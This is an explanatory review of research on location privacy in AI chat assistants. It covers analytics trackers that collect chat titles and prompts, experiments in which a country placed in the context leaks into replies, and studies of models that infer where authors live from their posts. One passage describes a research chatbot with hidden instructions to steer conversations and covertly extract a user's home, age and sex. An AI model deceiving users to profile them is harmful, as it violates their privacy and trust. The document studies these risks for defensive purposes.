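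Chat titles leak through analytics scripts, which have read the titles of web pages for years. On a shop's website, the page title is something like "Men's Running Shoes". Most assistants generate a short title for each chat and also use it as the page title, so the same scripts collect a summary of what the user asked. All nine services that Bekos and colleagues examined action by action sent a title when the user went back to an older chat, and six also sent the title or the prompt when the user submitted a question. You.com puts the user's prompt into the page's web address, so Google received each prompt about 92 times.

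Thirteen of the general chatbots leaked a title or a prompt, and eleven of those also sent the user's email address to a tracker, sometimes in scrambled form. For eight chatbots, the same company received both. For six of those eight, Bekos and colleagues found both in one request or found an identifier linking them.

IMDEA's researchers say they have no evidence that anyone at an advertising company reads the chats, according to Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*. *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they planted test links in Grok conversations and that the links were opened 70 times from 14 countries, though this doesn't show who or what opened them. In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner criticized the group's preliminary report from May as more dramatic than its evidence, arguing that a leaked link gives access to a conversation only if outsiders can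 open it, which was true of Grok and some settings of Perplexity but not of ChatGPT or Claude. This matters less for place names, because a chat's title can contain one without anybody opening the chat.

The results also describe the assistants as they were when tested. During the Stony Brook study, ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that had been collecting conversation content, and the legal chatbot TheLawGPT fixed its leak after the researchers reported it.

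### A place name in a prompt or title

The Stony Brook prompts for general chatbots happened to name places. One asked about the weather in a city, and the other asked for a dentist in a neighbourhood of that city. You.com, Writesonic, ZenoChat and Kimi sent the exact prompt to trackers, so the trackers received the place names too.

A title would disclose the city only if it named it, which "Weather forecast" would not. Bekos and colleagues don't count how many titles included the place. They searched for whole prompts and whole titles, so they would also have missed a request that carried only the city's name. The number of services that disclose place names could therefore be lower or higher than 21.

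Titles can contain a place. MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026) quotes one that Claude generated in the Madrid study: "Mortgage affordability on $85k salary in NYC". It is less clear whether outsiders receive Claude's titles. According to MacSouverain, the Madrid researchers didn't see Claude send this title anywhere. Earlier in 2026, Jazlan and colleagues found that Claude put a word from their prompt into the page title and that Intercom, which supplies customer-support chat windows, collected it. Anthropic may have changed the page between the two studies, or their methods may detect different things.

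A tracker can already estimate a user's city from their IP address. A place name in a prompt adds the most information when that estimate is poor, as on mobile networks and VPNs, or when the prompt names a neighbourhood. The place in a prompt isn't always where the user is. People ask about the weather at their parents' house and about dentists in a town they plan to move to. These places may be more valuable to an advertiser than the user's current location, and may also be more private.

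Answers can leak as well. Jazlan and colleagues found that on three services, Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay a visitor's session, received readable parts of the reply along with the prompt. If a model adds the user's town to an answer without being asked, as in the forum thread, such a tool can send the town to a company even if the prompt didn't mention it.

Users can block the scripts in their browser, which would have stopped the leaks that Bekos and colleagues observed, but this doesn't stop a provider's own servers from forwarding data to advertisers. Users can also refuse cookies, but this helps unevenly. Rijo reports that 80.8% of the outside services in the Madrid study stayed active after a refusal.

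### Did anyone measure location itself?

Neither study set out to look for location data. The Stony Brook researchers looked for prompts, titles and email addresses, and the Madrid researchers looked mainly for "conversation artifacts" (links, titles, prompts and screenshots). Jazlan and colleagues came somewhat closer by searching the contents of requests for fields with the user's internet address or browser type, which they found on only one chatbot, Character.AI. This result is weak evidence of who could estimate a location, because every tracker gets the address anyway.

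LeakyLM, the Madrid group's preliminary report, also found that Perplexity sent the user's time zone and email address to Datadog, a company that monitors software performance. For Claude users who accepted all cookies, an Anthropic configuration file that the browser downloads listed the user's country among the data to forward to eleven advertising and marketing services, though the researchers couldn't observe the forwarding itself. The file excluded the conversation title.

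In the most precise finding, Cornelißen says Claude's Android app sends location coordinates and a device identifier to Sift Science, a fraud-detection company. The coordinates could be the phone's measured position or a point looked up from its internet address. A measured position would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the location it uses for security as a country or region. In either case, the transfer does not show that the model receives the coordinates.

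## Experiments that put a location in the prompt and watch the output

*Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, published in June 2026 by Naz Col and David Chan of the University of California, Berkeley, makes the comparison missing from the Outback campfire report. Col and Chan gave five models thousands of requests unrelated to place, with and without a country in the context, and counted how often the replies named that country.

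### How the experiment worked

The requests came from two public collections. WritingPrompts contains story ideas, and Infinite Chats contains open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor involving time." The researchers paired each of 52 story ideas and 100 open-ended requests with each of 193 countries, aiming for 10,036 stories and 19,300 other replies per model and method.

They inserted the country in three ways: in a profile block, which is a few lines marked as a user profile directly before the request; in a system prompt for "a user in" that country; or in both at once. They then compared two rates:

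$$\lambda_0 = \mathbb{E}_x[\,L(f(x), \ell)\,] \qquad \lambda_c = \mathbb{E}_x[\,L(f(x, c), \ell)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a request, $\ell$ is a country, and $c$ is the text that puts the country into the context. The model's reply is $f$, $L$ is 1 if the reply names the country and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over requests. The baseline rate $\lambda_0$ is the share of replies that name a given country when the context contains no location. The conditioned rate $\lambda_c$ is the share that name the country when the context contains it. If irrelevant locations didn't affect a model's replies, the two rates would be about equal.

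Software searched each reply for the name of the country in the context, or for any word of that name longer than three letters. A reply that mentioned Monaco didn't count if the context said Turkey. One match came from the model Qwen3-8B, with Kiribati in the context: "Time is a tide in Kiribati, rising with the sun's embrace".

### Leakage by model and method

On the open-ended requests, no model's baseline was above 0.04%. With a country in the context, the rates were:

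| Model | Profile block | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

Stories gave a similar picture. Their baselines were 0.2 to 0.8%, and Qwen rose to 21.3% with both methods together.

Col and Chan put Llama's largest increase at 793 times the baseline. The counts, 6,121 leaks against 8, give a ratio of 765, and the difference comes from rounding the baseline rate to 0.04%. Chance has a large effect on the ratio because there were so few baseline leaks. Four instead of eight would have doubled it. The rise in the leak rate from about 0.04% to 31.7% is more stable.

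A bigger problem is that Llama's 22.3% for the profile block doesn't match the detailed results, which list 1,714 leaks in a stated sample of 19,300 replies, or 8.9%. The rates for the other two methods match 19,300 replies. The 22.29% printed in the detailed results would need a sample of about 7,690, or about 40 requests per country instead of 100. Part of the run may be missing, as with GPT-5-nano's combined condition, where a note gives a sample of only 5,363. Llama's results have no such note, so either the rate or the sample size is wrong.

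### Profile block or system prompt

Claude named the country four times as often after a profile block as after a system prompt. Gemini and Qwen also leaked more with the profile block, while GPT-5-nano leaked more with the system prompt. Llama's result depends on which of the two inconsistent figures is right.

A block in the user's turn may work like part of the request, while a system prompt works more like background. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) report results consistent with this. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to reveal the word, and asked for a story. A second model then saw two stories and had to pick the one written with that word, so guessing would be right half the time. For stories by DeepSeek V3.2, it was right 78% of the time when the word had been in the system prompt and 94% when it had been in the user's message. Putting the word in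 the user's message raised accuracy for all five models in this comparison.

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, found a larger effect from the system prompt, but on a different measure. They told six commercial models which demographic group the user belonged to and asked them to describe various groups. The descriptions were more biased when this information was in the system prompt. A developer therefore can't assume that one position is safer for every purpose.

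It is also unclear whether the Berkeley comparison isolates the effect of the profile block. According to the appendix, the system prompt included the country and was the same in all conditions. If that is accurate, the profile-block condition had the country in both the system prompt and the block.

### An empty profile field

The researchers also kept the profile wording but replaced the country with the word "Unknown". Llama's leakage was then 0.48% with the block, 2.23% with the system prompt and 2.86% with both, or 12, 56 and 72 times the baseline. Some replies used the placeholder as a place name, as in "the kingdom of Unknown". Col and Chan conclude that the format of a user profile affects the output even when it contains no location. They split the conditioned rate into factors:

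$$\lambda_c = \lambda_0 \cdot \alpha_{\text{struct}} \cdot \alpha_{\text{sem}}$$

The structural factor $\alpha_{\text{struct}}$ is the "Unknown" rate divided by the baseline. The semantic factor $\alpha_{\text{sem}}$ is the rate with a real country divided by the "Unknown" rate. With both methods together, 0.04% × 72 × 11 gives the 31.7% in the table. The paper puts the semantic factor between 8 and 11, but the printed rate of 22.29% for the profile block implies a factor of 46, and even 8.9% would imply 18.

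The structural factor also compares two different things, because the software looked for the name of a country in the baseline but for "Unknown" with the empty profile. "Unknown" is an ordinary word that could appear in a story about an unknown caller or planet, so a fair comparison would need its frequency in replies written without any profile, which the researchers don't report. Their examples show that models sometimes treat an empty field as a place, but not that an empty profile makes a model 72 times as likely to name a real country. When "Unknown" does leak, it shows only that the software had a location field.

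### Differences between regions

To compare regions, the researchers divided the average rate at which replies named the country in each region by the model's average over all countries. Oceania had the highest ratio, averaged over the three methods, in all five models, and Asia had the lowest or second lowest. For Claude with a profile block, replies named the country about 23% of the time for Oceania (a ratio of 1.42) and 12% for Asia (0.77).

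Part of this gap may come from the search rule. A search for "Australia" also finds "Australian", but a search for "Thailand" misses "Thai", and "Uzbekistan" misses "Uzbek". The researchers also checked whether leakage correlated with national wealth, internet use or enrolment in higher education. Only enrolment had a statistically significant correlation, and it was weak (−0.20), so it explains little of the difference between countries.

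### An attempt to train the leakage away

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen, training them further on examples that each paired a country with a neutral answer. The answer stayed the same whichever country was in the context, so the models should have learned to ignore the country. The leakage rate barely changed, going from 13.74% to 13.56% for Llama and from 12.80% to 12.88% for Qwen, and both changes are well within what chance would produce.

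Col and Chan conclude that the models acquired this bias in their original training and that light fine-tuning can't remove it. They also interpret Qwen's slight increase as resistance to the new training. One training recipe on two small models is too little evidence for these conclusions, especially since the increase could be noise. They also don't report whether the fine-tuned models learned to give the neutral answers even on the training examples, so the training may not have worked.

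### What a search for country names misses

One of the study's sample replies mentions Bishkek for Kyrgyzstan, and another mentions Sydney for Australia. The search described in the appendix would miss both unless the reply also named the country. The researchers also cut every reply to 500 characters, so a story that first named the country in its third paragraph probably didn't count. They acknowledge that their method misses slang, cultural references and stereotypes. The location therefore probably influences replies more than the table shows.

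The secret-word experiment gives an idea of how much a search for names can miss. None of the stories contained the secret word, yet the second model matched words to stories with up to 79% accuracy in the system-prompt condition. In one story that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote with the secret word "lighthouse", an old man climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In a harder version, the guesser had 20 attempts to name the word, and it succeeded for 14 of 30 Opus stories. The secret words weren't place names, but a seaside home town could plausibly affect a story in the same way.

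When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid everything associated with the word, most wrote stories so far from it that the avoidance was detectable. An operator's rule against mentioning the user's city, like the one in My AI's system prompt, could therefore keep the name out of a story and still leave clues. Short jokes, unlike the stories, did not reveal the word. Several models told the same stock joke regardless of what the word was.

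A location in the prompt can also make writing more uniform. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, took 24 story prompts in several languages and generated 30 stories from each, with and without the sentence "I live in [country]". Adding the sentence made the stories more alike in all five models tested, though only slightly in GPT-4o, and a model acting as judge rated them more stereotyped. The same sentence made answers to questions about local culture much more accurate.

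### Cities, search tools and fuller prompts

The Berkeley experiment used countries, but the location lines that users have extracted from deployed assistants sometimes name a city. The experiment doesn't show whether a city would come up in replies less often than a country, because it is less well known, or more often, because it suggests a concrete setting.

Its system prompt was also very short. It had no guidance on when to use the location, which a product's instructions might include, and its instruction to "avoid being generic" may have encouraged local detail. The measured rates therefore apply to bare prompts and may not carry over to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude as consumers use them.

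Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, sent 300 questions to a small GPT-5.4 model, repeated each one with 19 different cities in the location setting of OpenAI's search tool for developers, and compared the websites the model cited. Their index is the overlap in sources between two identical requests minus the overlap when the location differs, so zero means location had no effect beyond ordinary variation. Between two US cities, the index was 0.14 for "near me" questions and 0.00 for questions unrelated to place, such as which robot vacuum is best. The model included the city in all its searches for "near me" questions and in none for the unrelated ones.

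This result and the leakage rates in the Berkeley study measure different things, so this one may not be as much better as it looks. An answer's wording can change while the websites it cites stay the same, and a model has less freedom in answering a question about vacuum cleaners than in writing a story. This study also put the location in a tool setting instead of a sentence about the user. In a smaller check with six locations, the full-size model's sources for unrelated questions did vary somewhat, with an index of 0.11.

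OpenAI's documents don't specify whether the location travels only in the query. The study also found that when developers use the tool, the results differ by city even if the model's queries don't name the city, so the search system must receive the location separately.

Google's Gemini, by contrast, gave results that depended on the country of the network connection, not on the coordinates that the researchers supplied. Its sources changed from one country to another even for questions unrelated to place (0.23), but New York and Los Angeles gave the same results. This is weaker evidence of what the model was given, because searches from different countries may return different websites even if the country is never in the model's context.

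Fuller system prompts don't necessarily solve the problem. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used system prompts modelled on ones extracted from real assistants and filled them with stored facts about a user, some of them irrelevant to the question. Across 18 models, failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3, with a median of 53%. These rates overstate how often models fail in normal use, because the researchers searched for difficult cases and counted a failure if any one of three replies misused a fact. Telling models to ignore memories by default reduced failures but also made the models miss helpful facts.

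The problem also occurs with other personal details. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models profiles with details such as age, profession and health, but no location. The models brought these details into answers that didn't need them and recommended a narrower range of options than they did without a profile.

### When leakage harms privacy

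Leakage harms privacy mainly when the user publishes or forwards the reply. For someone reading that text, the ratio between the two leakage rates matters more than the rates themselves. If a model often mentions Kiribati when the prompt places the user there but almost never does otherwise, the name is strong evidence of where the user was. The evidence is weaker if the user might have asked for that setting, and a reader usually can't know whether they did. Many people could still be the user even when the country is known, though Kiribati has only about 130,000 inhabitants.

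The risk grows with the number of replies a person publishes. At Claude's rate of 16.0% with a profile block, someone who posted 20 replies would have a 97% chance of naming their country at least once. At the 3.8% rate measured with a system prompt, the chance would be 54%. These estimates hold only if the requests resemble those in the experiment and leaks occur independently, but leaks may cluster in certain kinds of request.

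Some replies, such as emails and applications, are meant for other people. A letter to a landlord can require the user's address, but including it in a public complaint about the landlord can be dangerous. *HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of memory systems, includes 729 tasks in which some stored facts belong in the text and others don't. With the user's data in the context, the model disclosed 51% of the facts it should have withheld, compared with 1% without memory, but the share of helpful replies also rose from 34% to 95%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a similar test, CIMemories, in which a model has a profile of 100 or more facts and might have to write an email to a landlord. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports inappropriate disclosure rates of up to 69% for leading models in that test. None of these figures is for location alone.

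### When it is only poor service

A location can make an answer worse without revealing anything. In an older experiment, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, 2024) put short biographies before multiple-choice questions. The version of Claude Opus available then was less accurate for well-educated users from Iran than with no biography, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed almost no difference between countries for such users. The Iranian users would have received worse answers even if nobody else read them. An unwanted metaphor about Kiribati is a much milder case, and the user can ask for another.

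Users often want a local answer, though, as Col and Chan note. They trace the leakage to prompts that supply a location without saying whether to use it. But when the prompt left out the city, the model in the search experiment responded to 63% of "near me" questions by asking for a postal code or city, compared with 4% when the prompt included one.

Asking which country the user is in is at least better than assuming the wrong one. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven models 60 questions about subjects such as taxes and unemployment insurance without naming a country. When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of the replies to English questions assumed US rules, and 53.3% of the replies to Chinese questions assumed China's. Someone in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance in English could therefore get an answer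 about the American system. Adding a line with the user's country to the prompt might prevent this.

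## Attack studies that infer location from what people write

In attack studies, researchers give a model somebody's writing, ask where the author lives, and compare the answer with the labeled location. The model gets only the writing, without an internet address or saved profile. In the Berkeley experiment, by contrast, researchers put a country in the prompt and looked for it in the output.

### How weak clues add up

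Some clues reveal a location because few places share them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 recognized the hook turn as a traffic manoeuvre used particularly in Melbourne. Other examples in the paper include a Vancouver commuter who mentions fare zones and a Singaporean who grumbles in the local variety of English about hawker centres. Weather and events become clues when a post has a date, because a complaint about hail on a particular afternoon fits only the places where it hailed.

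Most clues are weaker, and identifying a place takes several of them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) discusses a comment that mentions a roundabout, an "Industrial Area" and paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced milk tea. Many countries have roundabouts and industrial areas, but together with the tea and the price, they suggest Qatar.

The next example is invented. One person writes four posts in the autumn of 2024 and never names a town.

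| Post | Clue | Cities that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| "Two trams went past full, so I stood in the queue for half an hour" | British usage, trams | Birmingham, Blackpool, Edinburgh, London, Manchester, Nottingham, Sheffield |
| "Nipped into the John Lewis in town at lunch" | A department store in the city centre | Edinburgh, London, Nottingham |
| "Bacon cob, best part of a Friday" | A regional word for a bread roll | Nottingham |
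| "Can't park on our street all week, the fair's on" (early October) | A yearly event | Nottingham, probably near the fairground |

None of these posts reveals much by itself, and millions of people could have written the first. The fourth confirms the city and suggests a neighbourhood.

Crossing cities off a list makes the clues look more certain than they are. Somebody who grew up in Nottingham and moved to Edinburgh may still say "cob". It is more accurate to give each place a probability and adjust it with every clue:

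$$P(\ell \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \;\propto\; P(\ell)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is a place, $c_1$ to $c_n$ are the clues, $P(\ell)$ is the probability of the place before reading anything, and $P(c_i \mid \ell)$ is the probability that somebody living there would write clue $c_i$. Suppose Edinburgh and Nottingham are the only candidates and equally likely, and people in Nottingham write "cob" 30 times as often. That one word raises the probability of Nottingham from 50% to 97%. The formula assumes that the clues are independent, which they rarely are, and a language model doesn't explicitly calculate anything like it. But it explains why several weak clues can be as good as a strong one, and why large cities have an advantage, since their $P(\ell)$ is higher from the start.

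### 520 Reddit profiles

Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran the first comprehensive test of how well general-purpose language models infer personal attributes from text. They sampled 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the profiles themselves and labelled any of eight attributes they could work out: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, place of birth and current location. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it had been to find. While labelling, they could see which Reddit forum each comment came from, and they could use a search engine for the hardest labels. The nine models they tested were given only the comments and their dates.

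GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels that the researchers were at least "quite certain" of, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. The smallest Llama 2 model reached 51% and the largest 66%. GPT-4's first guess was right for 200 of the 232 location labels (86.2%).

The 86.2% figure covers labels of differing precision, so it isn't the share of cities guessed correctly. If the label was Cleveland, a guess of "Ohio" counted as "less precise", a separate category from correct. A guess of "London, UK" counted as correct when the label was only "United Kingdom", whether or not the person lived in London. Staab and colleagues don't break the result down by city, region and country.

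The models were also much cheaper and faster than people. Two researchers spent a week and 112 working hours on the labels, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 went through the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, or 4 cents per profile. The paper's headline figures, a hundredth of the cost and 1/240 of the time, come from this comparison. The time comparison favours the model somewhat, because GPT-4 handled eight profiles at once and the researchers were also rating certainty and difficulty. But even if GPT-4 had handled one profile at a time, it would have taken no more than 20 seconds for each and less than three hours in total. The low cost matters more for locating everyone who posts in a forum than for locating a single person, which someone could always do by hand.

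Old Reddit comments are probably in the models' training data, so a model might have recalled facts about the commenters instead of inferring them. To check, the researchers gave models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and compared the continuations with the originals. The models didn't reproduce the originals, apart from a few well-known jokes, web addresses and similar text. The researchers couldn't run this check on the Claude models.

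### What anonymisation left behind

The researchers then ran the comments through an anonymisation tool from Microsoft's Azure service. It replaced dates, numbers and the names of people, places, organisations and events with asterisks whenever it was at least 40% confident that it had found one. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to about 55%.

So the tool helped, but far less than one might expect given that it removed every place name it could detect. In the Nottingham example, it would probably mask the department store and leave the trams, the cob and perhaps the fair. Tools that rewrite whole sentences try to remove those clues as well.

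Masking worked best on the easiest labels, where people had more or less stated the fact. Across the five attributes tested, accuracy on those labels fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. It fell by 19 and 14 percentage points on the next two levels of difficulty, but by 32 points on the fourth, where labellers had often needed to look up a local name, which the tool could mask. The hardest level had only 13 labels, so its 8-point drop represents a single answer.

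### A chatbot that steers the conversation

An attacker who runs a chatbot can ask questions that draw out clues about where a user lives. Staab and colleagues built a bot that appeared to be a friendly conversation partner but had hidden instructions to find out the user's home, age and sex. The bot made up a personal story and followed it with a related question, for instance about local traffic or a favourite beer. After each answer, it updated its private notes and chose the next question.

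Testing this on people without their knowledge would have been unethical, so GPT-4 also played the users. In 224 conversations with 20 invented users, the bot got the location right 60.3% of the time.

The instructions told the simulated users not to name their city outright, but also to be specific and to let their answers strongly reflect their profiles. A real person might be vaguer, or might name the city when a friendly stranger asks. The experiment shows that a model can do this kind of questioning, but 60.3% isn't an estimate of how often it would work on real people.

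### Joining evidence from many posts

Since 2023, researchers have built more elaborate systems around the models. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) introduced AutoProfiler, which uses language-model agents to profile a person from their posts. In *GraphProfiler* (September 2026), Khan, He and colleagues tried to identify which posts had made an inference possible, so that a user could delete or reword only those.

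GraphProfiler stores each post in its own file. The model GPT-4o reads the files and extracts facts and connections, such as "coastal city" or "part-time work". Software records which post each came from. These form a network, or graph, of facts about one person. The software groups related facts, and the model summarizes each group. To locate the person, the system retrieves the facts relevant to location and asks the model for a named place, a confidence score and the records it relied on. Software then traces those records back to the posts.

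In one of the paper's examples, an invented user jokes about counting every yuan, mentions part-time jobs, and remarks on life in big cities. GraphProfiler uses the posts to infer a low income. The same posts also suggest a large city in China, although the user was talking about money.

Khan and colleagues tested location inference on SynthPAI, a public collection of synthetic profiles, using 700 labels for 269 users. All three methods they compared ran on GPT-4o. The graph didn't improve accuracy across all eight attributes: GraphProfiler was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% for AutoProfiler and 88.7% for the method of Staab and colleagues. On location, the best of the three methods scored at least 93.8%, and the researchers describe GraphProfiler as competitive.

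The location score is more lenient than the one from 2023 because it counts a correct broader place as a success, such as "Australia" for somebody who lives in Melbourne. Khan and colleagues give one score for all levels of precision, so their results don't show how often any of the three methods found the city.

To test whether the cited posts mattered, they took 30 synthetic users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly, deleted the cited posts and ran the system again. It got 66.4% of the attributes right, compared with 80.9% when they deleted the same number of random posts. Because the test started only from correct answers, ordinary variation between runs could lower both figures, so the 14.5-point difference is the better measure of the cited posts' effect. Location was among the attributes whose accuracy fell most without the cited posts. About two thirds of all the inferences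 were still correct, which suggests that other posts often contained enough evidence.

Khan and colleagues also used real Reddit histories, with 93,591 comments by 208 people, but only to infer age and sex. On those long histories, the older method failed for seven users because their comments didn't fit in the model's context, AutoProfiler finished only 144 of the 208 users, and GraphProfiler finished all of them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models with a larger context could reduce GraphProfiler's advantage.

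### When the model has to guess

GraphProfiler's instructions forbid the model to answer "Unknown" and require it to name a real place even when there is no direct evidence. The researchers call this a "forced attack policy". It makes methods easier to compare, because a cautious model doesn't lose points for declining to answer, but it also means that the accuracy figure includes guesses made without direct evidence.

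Suppose an attacker has 100 profiles, and only 60 contain good clues to a place. The numbers below are invented.

| | Model may decline | Model must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Places named | 60 | 100 |
| Correct | 54 | 64 |
| Wrong | 6 | 36 |
| Share of all profiles located correctly | 54% | 64% |
| Share of named places that are correct | 90% | 64% |

Forcing the model to guess improves its result on the benchmark's usual measure from 54% to 64%. But it also produces six times as many wrong answers, and the attacker can't tell lucky guesses from well-founded ones. Confidence scores could help if high scores go with correct answers. Khan and colleagues collect such scores but don't report how well the scores predict whether a location is correct.

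Whether wrong guesses matter depends on the attacker. A stalker who acts on the wrong city travels for nothing or goes to someone else's home. An advertiser may not mind if a third of the guesses are wrong.

Some systems can leave a user's location undetermined. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a resource for studying how people discuss social groups, estimates where Reddit users live from their words, their choice of forums and when they post. It first separates US users from others, then picks a state or a world region. If the evidence for a state or region is weak, it keeps only the US or non-US label, and if there isn't enough evidence for that either, it records the location as unknown.

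Lucky guesses are a separate problem, which a control group can help correct. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, tested whether the recipient of a message could infer health conditions, religion or money troubles from the way an assistant had written it. They ran each test with and without the sensitive facts in the assistant's memory, then subtracted the rate at which the recipient named the right attribute without them. A location benchmark could do the same by removing the clues from a Londoner's posts and counting how often the model still guesses London. Neither Staab and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues report such a correction for location.

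### Real chat histories

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) provides the best evidence for private chats. In February 2026, paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories and stated where they lived. The researchers removed messages in which people described themselves, such as "as a 25 year old woman", then asked the open model Llama 3.3 70B to name the country of each of 1,057 users.

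The model guessed the right country for 81% of users, compared with 43% for always answering "India", the largest group. It was right for 59% when given only the first twentieth of each user's messages, and for 75% when given the first quarter. The paper's headline figure of 0.86 is an F1 score, which combines the share of a country's residents the model identified with the share of its guesses for that country that were right (precision). The F1 score is higher than the 81% accuracy partly because guessing a country outside the four, such as the United States, doesn't lower the precision for any of them.

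Accuracy was 95% for India, 81% for Brazil, 75% for Nigeria and 53% for Pakistan. More text didn't always help. For Brazilians, accuracy fell from 94% with a quarter of the history to 81% with all of it.

Here too the prompt required a country, so the errors show how the model guesses when forced to. Of 124 valid guesses outside the four countries, 113 were the United States or Britain. In its explanations, the model often treated fluent English or technical skill as signs of a Western user. Judging by the reported precision, it also wrongly placed about 60 people in India. These users' real countries stayed hidden only because the model had stereotyped them.

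The histories may also have contained more direct evidence of location than the word "anonymized" suggests. The filter's instructions covered age, gender, family role, religion and background, but not place of residence. It caught some messages about location, but others naming a town may have remained, so the result doesn't show how well a model can infer a country once the place names are gone.

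Published work on private chats seems to test location inference only at the country level, not for cities. A test for states or provinces would be possible with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. According to *WildFeedback* (2024), it contains a million conversations and lists each user's country and state, which its makers looked up from IP addresses using MaxMind's free database. Some of those labels would be wrong because IP geolocation is imperfect, and most of the conversations have only one exchange, which leaves little to infer from.

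### Who gets into a benchmark

The studies measured different things, so their location results don't form a trend.

| | Writing | Model | What counts as correct | Location result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Real Reddit comments | GPT-4 | The place the labellers chose, at their level of precision | 86.2% |
| Khan and colleagues | Synthetic comments | GPT-4o | The labelled place, or a correct region or country | At least 93.8% for the best method |
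| Zaman and Garimella | Real ChatGPT messages | Llama 3.3 70B | The country the user reported | 81% |

The biggest limit on the 2023 result is that Staab and colleagues could assign a location with reasonable certainty to only 232 of the 520 profiles. GPT-4 agreed with them on 200, which is 86.2% of the labeled profiles and 38% of the full sample. Nobody knows whether its guesses for the other 288 were right. The 86.2% therefore describes only people whom a careful human reader could also locate. The true success rate over all 520 could be well above 38%, because a model may use clues that people miss, but the study can't measure that.

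Even the sample of 520 isn't typical of Reddit. The researchers took comments only from 381 forums likely to reveal personal facts, many of them devoted to a city, state or country. They didn't give the models the forum names, but somebody posting in Houston's forum is likely to be writing about Houston to other people who live there.

The labels are also the researchers' own inferences, which the Reddit users never confirmed. When two researchers labelled the same quarter of the data, they agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, and most of the disagreements were small, such as Boston versus Massachusetts. This suggests the labelling was consistent, but if a comment misled both the researchers and GPT-4 in the same way, the benchmark would count GPT-4's wrong guess as correct.

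Large cities probably also make the results look better. The forum list includes Chicago, Toronto and Sydney but few small towns. A model that recognizes a big city but can't tell two villages apart would do well on such data. None of the three studies reports accuracy by size of town, so we can conclude little from them about people in small places, for whom a correct guess is most revealing.

Synthetic profiles may make the test too easy, though the evidence is mixed. A language model that invents a Melbourne resident may mention trams and hook turns, which another model will associate with the city. Real residents give such obvious clues less often and mostly write about other things. But on 525 synthetic examples that Staab and colleagues released, GPT-4 scored 73.7% across all attributes, which is lower than on the real profiles. Those examples were single replies built to hide one fact,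 though, while a real profile usually had several comments.

Location could be easier or harder to infer from private chats than from public posts. People don't usually discuss local news with an assistant as they might with neighbours, but they do paste in letters and ask about their own commute. Zaman and Garimella's classifier found personal information in 34.5% of messages. Of those, 11% were mainly about location or travel, or nearly 4% of all messages. The classifier treated questions as being about the user unless the user indicated otherwise, so it will have counted some questions about other people's towns.

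All these tests may underestimate the risk in some respects. Their models are old by the standards of late 2026. The 2023 test gave a search engine to its human labellers but not to GPT-4, and GraphProfiler didn't let its model search the web either. An attacker's model could look up a local festival, or check which towns had a power cut on the day somebody complained about one.

### A stranger's model and the user's own assistant

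These studies all test what a model can infer when someone instructs it to. That is the right test for a stranger profiling an author, because the stranger has only the posts to work from. In *Position*, a paper on neglected privacy risks, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) separate this kind of inference from leaks of a user's own chats. The victim here is a "bystander", and a malicious user learns the secret. They surveyed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that this kind of inference and two other neglected risks together made up less than 8% of the research. Models' refusals offered little protection in 2023, when Anthropic's models declined 2.8% of the requests and Google's declined 10.7%, in some cases apparently because the comments touched on subjects such as domestic violence.

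An assistant talking to its own user, by contrast, often already has an approximate location from the internet address, so working out the city from the text adds nothing. Inference matters more when the user has turned location off or is using a VPN, or when the conversation reveals a neighbourhood and the address lookup gives only a city. The assistant also normally has much less text in its context than the donated histories contained. Zaman and Garimella's test is closer to what a provider or advertiser could do if it ran a model over years of chats to profile users.

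None of these studies measures how often an assistant infers its user's location without being asked, or uses that location in a reply. A model that can place the writer of the four posts in Nottingham may never do so while helping with a spreadsheet. Users might welcome the inference when they ask for a dentist and object to it in other conversations. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) examines how people react to what a model infers from their own conversation histories.

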